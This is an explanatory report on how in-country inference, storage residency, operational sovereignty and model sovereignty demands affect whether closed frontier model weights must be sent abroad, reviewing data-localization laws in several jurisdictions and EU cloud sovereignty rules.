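# Why in-country inference requirements put frontier model weights in other countries

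## Three different demands: data residency, operational sovereignty and model sovereignty

In-country inference means running an artificial intelligence (AI) model on computers inside the country whose data the model processes. Governments, banks and hospitals often ask foreign AI companies for it, usually to keep sensitive records under national law or out of a foreign power's reach. A computer that runs a model needs a copy of it, so a company that agrees to process data in a country normally has to send the model there too.

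In that case, the model's weights travel. Weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them or more, that training produces and that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a readable copy of the weights can run the model. Running a trained model on an input, such as a question or a document, is called inference. It takes place on accelerators, specialized chips that are usually graphics processing units (GPUs). Some developers publish the weights of their models, which are then called open-weight models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models private and sell access over the internet. A closed frontier model is one that is among the most capable available and whose developer does not publish its weights.

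Suppose a health ministry wants to summarize patient records with a closed frontier model, and its tender asks for the model to be "kept in the country". The ministry may only want the records to stay in the country. It may be worried about foreign control, and want its own people to run the service so that nobody abroad can read the records or switch the service off. Or it may want to hold the model itself, as it holds its archives. A developer that misreads the request could hand over its model weights, its most valuable asset, when the ministry only wanted the records stored domestically.

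Ministries do not always make all three demands at once. *Ukraine to pick AI models operated without provider control, official says* (Marchandon and Lo Nostro, Reuters, July 2026) describes the assistant in Ukraine's government app, which sends queries to Google's closed Gemini model on servers in the European Union after the government removes personal data. The ministry in charge therefore tolerates processing abroad, at least for now. For the future, its chief AI officer, Roman Kyslyi, wants models that Ukraine can run on its own servers, where no provider can restrict them or turn them off. A model's country of origin does not matter to him, as long as the vendor lets Ukraine run it on Ukrainian machines.

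### The path of a prompt

Each of these demands applies to different machines. Suppose an official at the health ministry uploads a patient's file as a PDF and asks for a summary. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*, a help page for business customers, explains which stages of such a request stay in the customer's chosen region. Other closed services work in broadly similar ways.

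1. The official's browser sends the file, encrypted, to a gateway. This server checks the account and picks the machines that will handle the request. It processes the prompt and has no need to keep it. OpenAI may carry out both authentication and routing outside the region.

2. Ordinary servers with general-purpose processors (CPUs) pull the text out of the PDF and coordinate the remaining steps. They, too, only process. OpenAI allows for this work to happen outside the region, text extraction included, so the whole patient file may cross a border before it gets to the model.

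3. An accelerator, or more often a group of them, computes the summary from the prompt and the weights together. This again is processing only. The prompt passes through in seconds or minutes, while the weights stay loaded for the next customer. For customers with the right setting, OpenAI guarantees that this step happens in the region.

4. The provider writes logs. Some contain no content, only such things as the time and the account. Others do: OpenAI's documentation for programmers describes abuse-monitoring logs, which help the company to catch misuse and may contain prompts and responses. Logs are storage, even if few customers think of them that way. For ChatGPT Business, a plan for smaller organizations, OpenAI stores the abuse-monitoring logs in the United States whichever region the customer has chosen.

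5. The conversation and the uploaded file go onto disk, so that the official can return to them tomorrow. This is storage in the plain sense, and OpenAI keeps it in the chosen region, backups included.

If the official also lets the assistant search the web or call an outside application, the search company or application provider receives part of the request and handles it under its own terms.

Inference leaves lasting records only in logs and on disk, and it uses the weights only at the accelerator. A country can therefore require saved files to stay within its borders without requiring the model to move. If it requires processing to happen there too, the accelerators must be in the country, and so must the weights.

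### What has to be local under each demand

Data residency is a requirement that data stay in a named place. The term may cover storage alone or processing as well. Storage residency covers where data at rest, such as saved chats and files, is kept, while inference residency covers where accelerators process the data.

OpenAI already treats storage and inference as separate residency options. It announced data storage in Europe in February 2025 but didn't add the option of in-region GPU inference until January 2026, according to *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025) and its later updates. OpenAI's help page now lists ten regions for storage and three for inference: Europe, the United States and the United Arab Emirates. A hospital in Canada or Japan can therefore keep its chat history in the country but gets no commitment about where inference runs.

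*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, defines "jurisdiction-bounded inference" more broadly than OpenAI defines inference residency. Its definition requires in-region processing as well as controls at the edge of the network and audit logs that stay in the same jurisdiction. A buyer who asks for local inference should find out which definition the seller uses.

Operational sovereignty is control, free of foreign direction, over who runs a service, who can access it and whether it keeps running. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes it from legal sovereignty, which covers jurisdiction, compliance and formal ownership. A customer can easily have one without the other. *DICOMPUTE* (2026), a proposal for spreading inference over many operators' machines, notes that local machines may still depend on foreign login services, software updates and custody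 of encryption keys, or on a foreign control plane, the software that starts, stops and configures the rest of the system. For example, a ministry does not control a server in its own basement if the server cannot start each morning without authorization from a computer abroad.

*The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) sorts the "sovereign" clouds of the big US companies by who runs them. Some are run by the US company itself, with extra technical controls, and others by a local partner. For defense and similar uses, cleared local personnel run a system that has no connection to the company's global network. In the brief's assessment, Amazon's European cloud, which it owns through German subsidiaries, protects less against foreign legal demands than a cloud controlled by a local partner, even though EU residents run it.

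Model sovereignty is lawful possession and control of the model itself, including the power to run, change and keep it. Owning the weights outright provides this, and a lasting license nearly does. Closed developers generally offer neither. Meinhardt and colleagues report that OpenAI has said its program for governments does not aim to help countries own their models. The program offers access to OpenAI's models from local data centers, with some adaptation to local needs. Buyers may also overlook that possession has a limit, because models age. *Sovereign AI* (2025), a study of national AI strategies, warns that continuous updates and links to external services can gradually introduce foreign dependencies into a model that began as sovereign.

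The table gives the minimum that each demand requires. "Encryption keys" are those that unlock the customer's data.

| What must be local | Storage residency | Inference residency | Operational sovereignty | Model sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved data | Yes | Usually, as a companion demand | Usually | As the holder decides |
| Processing on accelerators | No | Yes | Only if the demand covers the model as well as the service around it | As the holder decides, in practice yes |
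| Staff | No | No | Yes | Yes, or a contractor of the holder's choice |
| Encryption keys | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A copy of the weights | No | Yes, in the hands of the developer or its cloud partner | Only if the demand covers the model as well as the service around it | Yes, in the customer's hands |
| Ownership of the weights | No | No | No | Yes, or a lasting license to run and change them |

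The "yes" for a copy of the weights under inference residency does not account for methods that encrypt the computation or split it between countries. Without those methods, running a model on accelerators in a country requires a copy of its weights there.

A customer who holds the encryption keys can lock the provider out of stored data, and Meinhardt and colleagues describe a Microsoft service that works this way. On an ordinary accelerator, however, the data has to be readable while the computation runs, so the keys do not stop the operator from seeing it during processing. This is also true of domestic operators. *DICOMPUTE* notes that a hospital which processes records on its own GPU may still expose them to its own administrators.

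In the most common arrangement for a closed model, the developer, or a cloud company on its behalf, loads the weights onto accelerators in a data center in the ministry's country, and the ministry sends its prompts there. This satisfies inference residency but falls far short of model sovereignty, because the ministry cannot inspect the weights, retrain them or keep them when the contract ends. The ministry also remains exposed to foreign law. Microsoft and Amazon promise to contest in court any order to suspend their European services, and Meinhardt and colleagues read such promises as an admission that US jurisdiction still applies. The developer, meanwhile, takes on most of the risk of exporting its model, because a usable copy is now in a building where another state's police and courts have authority.

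Operational sovereignty is possible with or without a local copy of the model weights. Without a copy, the ministry might hire a domestic company to run the gateway, the user accounts and the file store. The company holds the keys, removes names from the records and forwards the rest to a model abroad. The ministry then decides who sees the records and can redirect its traffic to another model, but it cannot keep the foreign model running against the developer's will. With a copy, the domestic company also runs the accelerators.

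Even a domestic operator may not be able to guarantee continued access to a model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), an analysis of national dependence on foreign AI, points out that when a US export order led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, businesses that used them through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time. The model's supplier had to comply, regardless of who ran the machines. A customer who wants to keep using a particular closed model after such an order needs a copy that the developer cannot recall, which turns the demand for operational sovereignty into a demand for model sovereignty.

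### How the European Commission divides sovereignty

The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework*, published on October 20, 2025, is the most detailed official attempt to say what buyers should ask for. It sets out criteria for rating companies that bid to supply EU institutions with cloud services. It applies only to the Commission's own tenders, though Bertuzzi (2025), in *Cloud providers see EU Commission set out its approach to ‘cloud sovereignty’*, thought it might preview the planned Cloud and AI Development Act.

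The framework has eight objectives, each with a share of a total score. Supply chain sovereignty counts for 20%. Strategic, operational and technology sovereignty count for 15% each, and legal sovereignty, data and AI sovereignty, and security and compliance for 10% each. Environmental sustainability makes up the last 5%. For each objective, the Commission divides the bidder's points by the maximum and multiplies the result by the objective's share:

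Sovereignty score = Σ (points won ÷ maximum points) × share of the objective

This scheme covers data residency in a single line. Under data and AI sovereignty, the Commission looks for "strict confinement of storage and processing to European jurisdictions", with no fallback to other countries. This covers inference as well as storage, so a bidder that offers a closed model can comply only with accelerators, and therefore weights, in Europe. Read literally, the requirement also rules out text extraction and routing outside Europe, which OpenAI's inference residency allows.

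The Commission has a separate objective for operational sovereignty, under which it assesses whether European operators can run and maintain the service without a foreign vendor. It puts some of what the table above counts as operational sovereignty under other objectives: control over encryption keys under data and AI, exposure to foreign law under the legal objective, and the ability to continue after a vendor withdraws support under the strategic objective.

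The Commission's scheme has no separate objective for model sovereignty. Different parts of the scheme cover elements of it: where companies create and register intellectual property, whether software comes with open licenses, and how far AI models "are developed, trained, hosted, and governed under EU control". The text does not mention model weights, so an official could apply it in full, and require a foreign developer to install its weights in Europe, without having to consider them.

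Moving all its processing to Europe would raise a bidder's score only a little. If the move took the bidder from half marks to full marks on data and AI sovereignty, which counts for 10% of the score, its total would rise by five points out of a hundred. But the score only ranks bidders that have already met a minimum on a different measure, the Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Level (SEAL). The levels run from SEAL-0, exclusive foreign control, to SEAL-4, complete EU control with no critical foreign dependencies. A bidder's overall level is the lowest it reaches on any objective.

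The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance*, which followed the first tender, explains what the levels involve. That tender required SEAL-2, which for data and AI means that the customer has full control of its data, including encryption, location and deletion, and can obtain the logs. An American closed model on European accelerators could in principle meet this. SEAL-3 calls for EU-designed AI, so a local copy of the weights can help a foreign developer reach SEAL-2 but no higher level. However, the level depends on which services the buyer deems critical, and that list must include computing, storage and the like but need not include a language model.

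Nobody can currently reach SEAL-4, the top of the scale, and the Commission concedes in its guidance that the level is not relevant today because Europe depends on foreign chips and other hardware. Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) similarly treats sovereignty as a spectrum of strategies for making independent decisions rather than as self-sufficiency. Bidders can therefore infer very little from the word "sovereign" in a tender until the buyer has named a level and an objective.

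### The case for sovereignty at the level of inference

Woodward and Rogoyski are more concerned with the risk of losing access to models than with where data is stored. They argue that small and middle powers cannot hope to train their own frontier models, since the cost of a leading training run has grown by a factor of two to three and a half each year. They instead propose several layers of protection. Governments should negotiate guarantees of access with the producing states, keep open-weight models as a hedge, pool computing capacity with their neighbors, and invest in talent and basic cyber security. The remaining layer is what they call inference sovereignty, which means running open-weight or licensed models for government and critical services on infrastructure under domestic control. They estimate its cost at tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

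Inference sovereignty is easily confused with inference residency. A foreign developer's data center in the capital provides inference residency but not inference sovereignty, because the developer controls it and can be made to shut it down. Woodward and Rogoyski distinguish between depending on a foreign-operated service and possessing something that a state can run under its own control, and they firmly favor possession. They advise that a fallback should consist of locally stored weights and enough accelerators to run them, since a hosted service can close overnight. They treat foreign visibility into sensitive data as a different problem, with mainly legal and institutional remedies. In the terms used here, inference sovereignty combines operational sovereignty with much of model sovereignty.

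Whether model sovereignty moves a closed model's weights depends on the word "licensed" in its definition. A state that runs an open-weight model doesn't need access to any developer's secret weights. But if it insists on licensing a closed frontier model and running it on machines its own people control, the developer must hand over the weights under terms that leave them far more exposed than they would be in a regional data center.

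How much capability a country loses by settling for open weights depends on the task. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British and American government evaluation from July 2026 of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting real software flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe outcome, the ability to run arbitrary code, while the best closed models did so on about twenty. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the results reflect those models' full abilities rather than what an ordinary customer gets. These are some of the hardest tasks in cyber security. A ministry that summarizes patient records can use a much less capable model, and Kyslyi told Reuters that the open models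 Ukraine had compared matched the remote-only ones on many tests.

A state that wants its own copy of a model must also pay for the hardware to run it. Kimi K3's developer recommends at least 64 accelerators, and without the hardware a state can only store the weights. Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that the case for paying rests heavily on one episode, the June 2026 withdrawal. Their argument is strongest for services that a country cannot go without for even a few weeks. For an office assistant, a second supplier may be enough protection.

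### Four contract clauses

Buyers rarely use these terms precisely. SiliconANGLE's *Sovereign AI* (2026), a trade analysis for corporate buyers, organizes the subject around the location of the data, custody of the keys, choice of model, identity of the operator and exposure to cost. The list is sensible but omits who holds the weights, which readers usually have to work out from the wording of the contract. The four clauses below are invented, but a supplier could meet any of them.

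A clause such as "The supplier shall keep all saved conversations, files and backups on servers in the country" requires only storage residency. The supplier can comply without moving any model weights, and the accelerators can be anywhere. The parties should still settle whether "saved conversations" includes the prompts in abuse-monitoring logs, because a provider may well keep those abroad.

The clause "The supplier shall store and process all customer content exclusively in the country" requires a copy of the model's weights in the country, although it does not mention a model. "Process" covers inference, which would have to run on accelerators in the country that hold the weights. It also covers text extraction and routing, so a service with OpenAI's kind of inference residency would not comply even if the weights were in the country. If the ministry was only worried about its archive,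 it can delete "and process", and the weights can stay abroad.

*"Only residents of the country, employed by a company registered there, shall administer the platform and hold its encryption keys."* This is a demand for operational sovereignty, and its effect on the model weights depends on what "the platform" includes. If it means the gateway, accounts and file store, a domestic company can run all of them in front of a model abroad, and no weights move. If it includes the accelerators, the developer has to let another company's staff administer machines that hold its weights. Read literally, the clause would allow those machines to be in another country, because it specifies who does the work but not where. Few buyers who write such a clause would accept that reading, so a supplier should ask before relying on it.

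*"If the supplier suspends the service for any reason, the customer may continue to run and adapt the model on its own servers."* This clause is the most demanding of the four, although it has no words about data or location. It gives the customer model sovereignty from the day of the suspension, but only if the customer, or a third party in the country, already holds the weights. A supplier that stops because its own government has forbidden the service is unlikely to be free to deliver a copy afterward.

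## What the law requires of storage, processing and models

A buyer who writes a clause requiring in-country inference usually has a law in mind, but the law often requires less than the clause does. A supplier should ask the buyer for the exact legal provision before agreeing to send its weights abroad.

### Five kinds of rule

Localization laws require organizations to store or process some data inside a country, or restrict sending it abroad. Their rules fall into five kinds, which differ in whether they permit remote inference (sending the input to accelerators in another country and receiving the output back).

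A local-copy rule requires an organization to keep a copy of certain data in the country but allows it to keep other copies abroad. A hospital under such a rule can send a patient's record to a model abroad if it keeps a copy in the country.

Under a storage-only rule, the data may be stored only in the country. The supplier can still run inference abroad, because an accelerator can process a prompt without keeping it, but it must not retain anything there. Abuse-monitoring logs are the usual obstacle. The supplier has to offer zero data retention, a commitment not to store inputs and outputs after returning the response.

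A conditional-transfer rule lets data leave the country if the sender meets conditions such as signing a contract with the recipient or getting a regulator's approval. A sender who meets them can lawfully use remote inference.

A local-processing rule forbids processing data abroad, so a closed model's weights have to be in the country. The exceptions are when the law has an applicable exemption or treats a data embassy (a data center under another country's law) as home territory.

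Finally, a public-purchasing rule binds the buyer. A ministry may buy only services that meet set criteria, while a private clinic can use any service that data protection law permits. Those criteria determine whether model weights must move into the country.

One law can contain several of these rules, so it is safer to sort individual provisions than whole laws.

### Six laws, provision by provision

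The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets conditions on transferring personal data to other countries, but it does not require anyone to store or process the data in Europe. Chapter V offers three main routes for these transfers. The European Commission can decide that a country protects data adequately, which lets data flow there freely. Without such a decision, the sender can rely on safeguards, most often standard contractual clauses drafted by the Commission, after checking that the recipient country's law would not undermine them. Article 49 adds narrow exceptions, such as explicit consent, which suit an occasional transfer better than a hospital's daily traffic. A hospital in Lyon can therefore lawfully use a model in Virginia if it has a valid route and meets the GDPR's other duties.

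The Reserve Bank of India's circular of April 6, 2018 is a storage-only rule. Payment companies must keep full transaction details "in a system only in India", although the foreign leg of a cross-border payment may also be stored abroad. The circular left open whether companies could process payments abroad. In June 2019, the bank clarified in a list of frequently asked questions that they may, but they must delete the data there and bring it back to India within one business day or 24 hours, whichever is earlier.

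For an Indian payment company that wants a foreign model to examine a suspicious transaction, this deadline matters more than where the accelerators are. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, so an ordinary account would break the rule. An account with zero data retention would probably comply, but this is not certain because the bank's answer is about processing payments, and fraud analysis by a language model is a related but different activity.

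Rule 15 of India's Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, which the government notified in November 2025, lets companies transfer personal data abroad, subject to any requirements the government sets about making the data available to foreign states and bodies under their control. Rule 13 is stricter, but it applies only to "significant data fiduciaries", which the government designates for reasons such as the volume or sensitivity of the data they handle. They must not let certain personal data, or "the traffic data pertaining to its flow", leave India. The government decides which personal data this covers, on a committee's advice, and the rules name none. Sending that data abroad for inference would be unlawful, and even the gateway's routing records would have to stay in India. Under the timetable published with the rules, both provisions take effect in May 2027.

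Russia's database law was at first close to a local-copy rule. From September 2015, anyone collecting Russian citizens' personal data had to record and store it in databases in Russia, and companies commonly kept a second copy abroad. Since July 1, 2025, an amendment has prohibited companies from using databases outside Russia to record, store, update or retrieve such data when collecting it, apart from a few exceptions. The law still separately requires companies to notify the regulator, Roskomnadzor, of cross-border transfers, and Roskomnadzor can forbid them.

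The order of storage and transfer therefore matters in Russia. A chatbot that writes a Russian user's details straight into a foreign database breaks the law. A company that saves the details in Russia before sending a prompt abroad has a much better case that it complies, if it has notified the regulator and nothing is stored abroad. It is debatable whether a prompt in an accelerator's memory is in a "database", but it is much harder to argue that a log of prompts is not one.

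China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, gives organizations three main ways to send personal information abroad under Article 38: a government security assessment, certification or a standard contract. Article 40 requires operators of critical infrastructure and organizations that handle large volumes of data to store personal information in China, and to pass the security assessment before sending any abroad.

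In March 2024, China's internet regulator set the thresholds for everyone outside critical infrastructure. A company needs none of the three routes if it has exported the non-sensitive data of fewer than 100,000 people since January 1 of the current year. The security assessment becomes compulsory above one million people, or at 10,000 people for sensitive data, which includes health data. A large Chinese hospital that sent its patients' records to a foreign model would soon reach the 10,000 threshold. Zero data retention would not help, because the thresholds depend on how many people's data has left the country, regardless of how long the recipient keeps it.

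The United Arab Emirates' Federal Law No. 2 of 2019, on information technology in health care, has the clearest local-processing rule of the six. Article 13 prohibits storing, processing, generating or transferring health data outside the country if the data relates to services provided in the country. The health authorities can make exceptions, and a 2021 ministerial decision did so for purposes such as telemedicine, laboratory tests abroad and insurance claims. The fine for a breach is 500,000 to 700,000 dirhams, roughly $136,000 to $191,000. A hospital in Dubai that wants to use a closed model to summarize patient records needs either an exception or a copy of the model in the Emirates.

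| Law | Storage | Processing | Models | Remote inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Chapter V | Anywhere, if transfer conditions are met | Anywhere, on the same conditions | No mention | Lawful on conditions |
| Reserve Bank of India circular (2018) and FAQ (2019) | Only in India, apart from the foreign leg of a payment | Allowed abroad, with deletion within a day at most | No mention | Probably lawful with zero data retention |
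| India's data protection rules (2025) | Free, except for data the government specifies | Free, with the same exception | No mention in the transfer provisions | Lawful, except for specified data |
| Russia's database law (amended 2025) | In Russia at the point of collection | Later transfer abroad possible after notice | No mention in the localization provision | Possible if the data goes to a Russian database first |
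| China's personal information law | In China for critical infrastructure and large handlers | Abroad by one of three routes, with exemptions | No mention in the transfer provisions | Lawful on conditions, harder with sensitive data |
| UAE health data law (2019) | Only in the UAE, with exceptions | Only in the UAE, with exceptions | No mention | Unlawful without an exception |

### Whether the laws mention models

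None of these localization provisions mentions an AI model or its weights. Most were written when lawmakers were thinking of databases, and they regulate the data that goes into a computation but not the other things the computation needs. Six laws are too few to prove that such laws rarely mention models, but these six include some of the best known and vary widely in strictness.

Legislators do write about weights in other contexts. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act exempts developers of some open models from documentation duties if they publish the "parameters, including the weights", but that provision does not address where a model runs.

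A localization law can still apply to weights indirectly, if the weights contain personal data. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, because someone may be able to extract the data from it. Hamburg's regulator had argued a few months earlier that language models do not store personal data. The question matters most when a customer adapts a model to its own records. If a Dubai hospital trains a model further on patient files, the developer may be allowed to bring the original weights into the UAE but not to take the adapted ones out.

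### Whether a prompt held abroad for seconds is a transfer

Suppliers of remote inference sometimes argue that conditional-transfer rules do not apply to them because a prompt only passes through the other country, spending a few seconds in an accelerator's memory. The argument has some basis, since Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, which applies a close relative of the GDPR, distinguishes transfer from transit. For example, if an email between two British companies happens to travel through a router in another country, no restricted transfer has taken place.

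Unlike a router, which passes on packets without using their contents, an accelerator running a model uses the contents to compute an answer. The GDPR's definition of processing covers "any operation" on personal data, including its use, and sets no minimum duration. The EDPB's guidelines on transfers, finalized in February 2023, set three tests for a transfer. The sender must be subject to the GDPR for the processing in question, it must disclose the data or otherwise make it available to another organization, and that organization must be in a country outside the European Economic Area. None of these tests depends on how long the recipient holds the data. The board also treats remote access from abroad as a transfer when it meets these tests, even if the recipient only views the data on a screen.

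In January 2025 the EU's General Court held in *Bindl v Commission* that the Commission had unlawfully transferred a German citizen's IP address to Meta in the United States, and awarded him €400. A "Sign in with Facebook" link on a page connected with a Commission website had sent the address when he clicked it. The case did not concern AI, and it arose under the data protection law for EU institutions, whose transfer rules closely resemble the GDPR's. But if sending one IP address abroad is a transfer, sending a prompt that contains a patient's history almost certainly is too.

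The transit argument is weak under the GDPR. Zero data retention lowers the risk to patients, which helps a hospital justify a transfer, but the hospital still needs a valid legal route for it. Under the board's three tests, a private person who types into a foreign chatbot makes no transfer, because the rules bind organizations that control or process data, not people disclosing their own. A company also makes no transfer when an employee opens its files on a business trip abroad, because no second organization receives them.

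Processing data abroad for even a few seconds violates the Emirates' health data law but not India's payment rule.

### The EU-US Data Privacy Framework after *Latombe*

A European customer of an American model can most easily send personal data to the US under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. The European Commission decided in July 2023 that US companies which certify to the framework's principles protect personal data adequately. A customer can send data to a certified company without standard contractual clauses. If the company has not certified, the customer needs the clauses or another safeguard.

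Lawyers distrust the framework because the EU's Court of Justice struck down both of its predecessors, Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the General Court to annul the framework. He argued that the US Data Protection Review Court, which hears Europeans' complaints about American surveillance, was not independent, and that US agencies could collect data in bulk without prior authorization from a judge or an independent authority.

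The General Court dismissed his case on September 3, 2025. It found that the rules on appointing and removing the review court's judges contain enough safeguards, and held that EU law requires judicial review of bulk collection after the fact but not necessarily approval beforehand. Because the court assessed the framework as it stood in July 2023, it did not consider later events, such as the January 2025 dismissal of three members of the US board that oversees privacy in intelligence work.

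Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice at the end of October 2025. The appeal does not suspend the Commission's decision, so the framework is still in force, and web pages that say it was struck down are wrong. Some writers may be confusing it with Privacy Shield. If the Court of Justice did annul the decision, European customers would have to fall back on standard contractual clauses, as they did in 2020. An annulment would not require local processing, although many buyers would probably act as if it did.

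### The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

According to Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, Article 31 of France's SREN Act already requires state cloud projects with sensitive data to use a service that is immune from foreign laws that apply abroad. In practice, this means a service with the SecNumCloud certificate from France's cybersecurity agency. French companies have obtained or sought the certificate for services built on American technology. S3NS uses Google's technology, and Bleu uses Microsoft's.

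The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) would apply a similar approach across the EU. The Commission proposed it on June 3, 2026, partly because it was concerned that three non-EU companies hold, by its count, more than 70% of the European cloud market. The proposal sets out four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services, which are separate from the SEAL levels in the Commission's own tenders. Providers would assess themselves for level 1, and independent auditors would check the other three.

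Every public body would have to use at least level 1, with exceptions if, for instance, no suitable service exists or the cost would be disproportionate. Governments would identify activities that help preserve public order, in sectors such as energy, health care, transport and defense, and assign each one to level 2, 3 or 4. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion, 2026) puts about 70% of public-sector activities at level 1, the mildest version of the rule.

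At level 1, the provider must have an establishment in the EU and keep its infrastructure, its assets and the customer's data there, "unless the public sector body explicitly requires otherwise". This exception could allow remote inference, but a supplier would need the instruction in writing. The data may move freely among the member states, so a ministry in Paris could use a model in Dublin. Technical support from outside the EU is allowed with safeguards. A provider controlled by a foreign country, or by a company from one, must guarantee that the country's laws do not require it to report software flaws to the authorities before the flaws are known to have been exploited. Chinese-controlled providers would struggle to meet this condition, since China requires companies to report newly found flaws to the state.

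Level 2 also requires the staff to be in the EU and to carry out all technical support from there. A foreign parent may still own the provider, but it must not be able to read customer data or disrupt or degrade the service. The provider must also show that nobody uses data generated by the service to train AI systems operated from outside the EU. In Warso and Irion's reading, the "sovereign" clouds of the big American companies could qualify for Level 2.

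At level 3 the staff must be EU citizens, and foreign control disqualifies a provider unless the Commission has recognized the country concerned. Recognition depends on several conditions, among them an adequacy decision under the GDPR, so recognition of the United States would depend partly on whether the Data Privacy Framework survives. The country must also have no measures that could oblige a provider to follow its sanctions or embargoes, except those that are legitimate under European law. The United States probably cannot qualify as long as it applies its sanctions to foreign subsidiaries or to the technology they use. A European company could still run American software at this level, but the developer of a closed American model would have to give the weights to an operator it does not control.

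Level 4 has no exception for recognized countries. The provider must also show that no foreign company has effective control over the design, development, maintenance and evolution of its software components. If a model counts as a software component, a closed American model cannot qualify, wherever its weights are stored, because the American developer decides what the next version will be. An open-weight model is more likely to qualify if a European operator can maintain and develop it independently.

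### Whether level 2 reaches the weights

Level 2 requires the provider's "infrastructure, assets, and personnel" to be in the EU. The proposal's annex on audit evidence defines assets as hardware and software, with libraries and cryptographic materials among the examples. It does not mention model weights.

An auditor would probably treat weights as assets in this sense, as part of the software that provides the service. The list of examples is open-ended, and auditors should also consider whether the service would fail if an asset became unavailable. A hosted model fails immediately without its weights. A developer could argue otherwise, because the proposal takes its definition of software from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, under which software consists of "computer code", and weights are numbers rather than instructions.

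The definition hardly affects the outcome, though. Infrastructure includes data centers and their computer systems, which have to be in the EU regardless, and accelerators there can't run a model unless its weights are there too. One introductory note places hardware "outside of the scope" of the criteria, but the annex on evidence calls for the addresses of data centers and proof that servers are in the EU. The most likely way to reconcile the two is that a provider may use foreign-made chips as long as it installs them in the EU.

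A public body at level 2 cannot waive this infrastructure requirement. It can waive the rule that customer data must stay in the EU by explicitly requiring otherwise, as at level 1. A ministry could therefore authorize its data to leave the EU and still be unable to buy a service whose accelerators are abroad. Encryption is not an easy way around the data rule, because auditors should look for evidence that even encrypted customer data stays in the EU unless the public body approves its transfer.

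A supplier might avoid the requirement by selling the model separately from the cloud service. The assurance levels apply to cloud services, which the proposal distinguishes from AI systems. If a certified cloud only connects the ministry to a model under the ministry's own contract, the supplier could argue that the model falls outside the audit. But buying access to a model over the internet may well count as buying a cloud service. European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) describes the classification used by the EU's cybersecurity agency, in which applications such as office software are one type of cloud service, and a hosted assistant is much like such an application. The supplier's argument is weaker still if the cloud provider itself passes prompts to the developer, because the developer is then a subcontractor and has to meet the same location rules.

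The list of audit evidence for level 2 also includes records showing that "the build, test and release locations are in the EU". The list is only indicative, and these records are meant to prove that nobody misuses the customer's data for training. An auditor should therefore apply this item to systems that handle customer data and not to the original training run, even though its wording alone would exclude any model trained in America.

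### What the clause on foreign restrictions means for an American model

Another level 2 condition in the proposal covers "sanction regimes, embargoes, or any equivalent legal or administrative measures" of another country, unless they are legitimate under EU or national law. In Inside Global Tech, the law firm Covington summarizes this condition as protection against foreign sanctions or "trade-control regimes", but the proposal does not mention trade controls. An export control that stops a model from serving European customers seems close enough to an embargo to count as equivalent, but a court could disagree.

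Suppose an American developer serves a European health ministry through an Irish subsidiary, and the US government orders the developer to withdraw the model, as it did with two of Anthropic's in June 2026. To keep its level 2 status, the subsidiary must have arrangements that prevent its parent from making it comply. The audit annex goes further and calls for evidence that the provider is "unable to comply, legally, technically and operationally" with a foreign request to disrupt the service. In practice, the subsidiary would need a working copy of the weights that its parent could not delete, lock or recall. It is doubtful that US export law would allow an American company to arrange this.

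The condition on foreign restrictions does not apply to an independent European cloud company that runs the model under license, because no American parent controls it. This holds at least if the developer only supplies software and takes no part in providing the service. The model then comes under the rules for foreign software. The cloud company must block any remote features that could materially disrupt the service, arrange audits of security-relevant source code, and keep a plan for moving to another product if a foreign country imposes restrictions. These rules are easier to meet because they accept that the model may become unavailable, as long as the customer has an alternative.

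Both arrangements conflict with a developer's wish to protect its weights. A developer might want a remote switch that disables a stolen copy, or might hold the decryption key at home and release it each time a server starts. Level 2 makes a local copy necessary, but a provider at that level would have difficulty keeping either safeguard, because the same mechanism could shut down the ministry's service.

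### Progress since June 2026

The act is still a proposal. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must agree on a text, and Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* (2026) notes that it may change in the negotiations. Parliament presented a report on November 11, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026). A week later, European Parliament Research still listed the act as legislation in progress. Several EU stakeholders supported the proposal, while others, mostly from outside the EU, were concerned about market access and considered it discriminatory.

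Some of the proposed changes would directly affect remote inference. The *Position Paper on the Cloud and AI Development Act CADA* (2026) from Eurosmart, a digital security industry association, calls for removing the exceptions that let customer data leave the EU at levels 2 and 3, and for closing level 3 to providers under foreign control. Warso and Irion want the Commission to hold a public consultation before it recognizes a foreign country for level 3. They also want to prohibit training on customer data without the public body's explicit authorization, because the current text covers data generated by the service but does not clearly cover everything a customer puts in.

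Even if the two institutions agreed quickly, the levels would not bind buyers immediately. Governments would have a year after the act enters into force to complete their risk assessments, and public bodies that needed to change provider would have up to another year. Level 2 is not yet a legal obligation, and any tender that calls it one is wrong, although buyers may adopt the same criteria voluntarily.

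### Demands that go beyond the law

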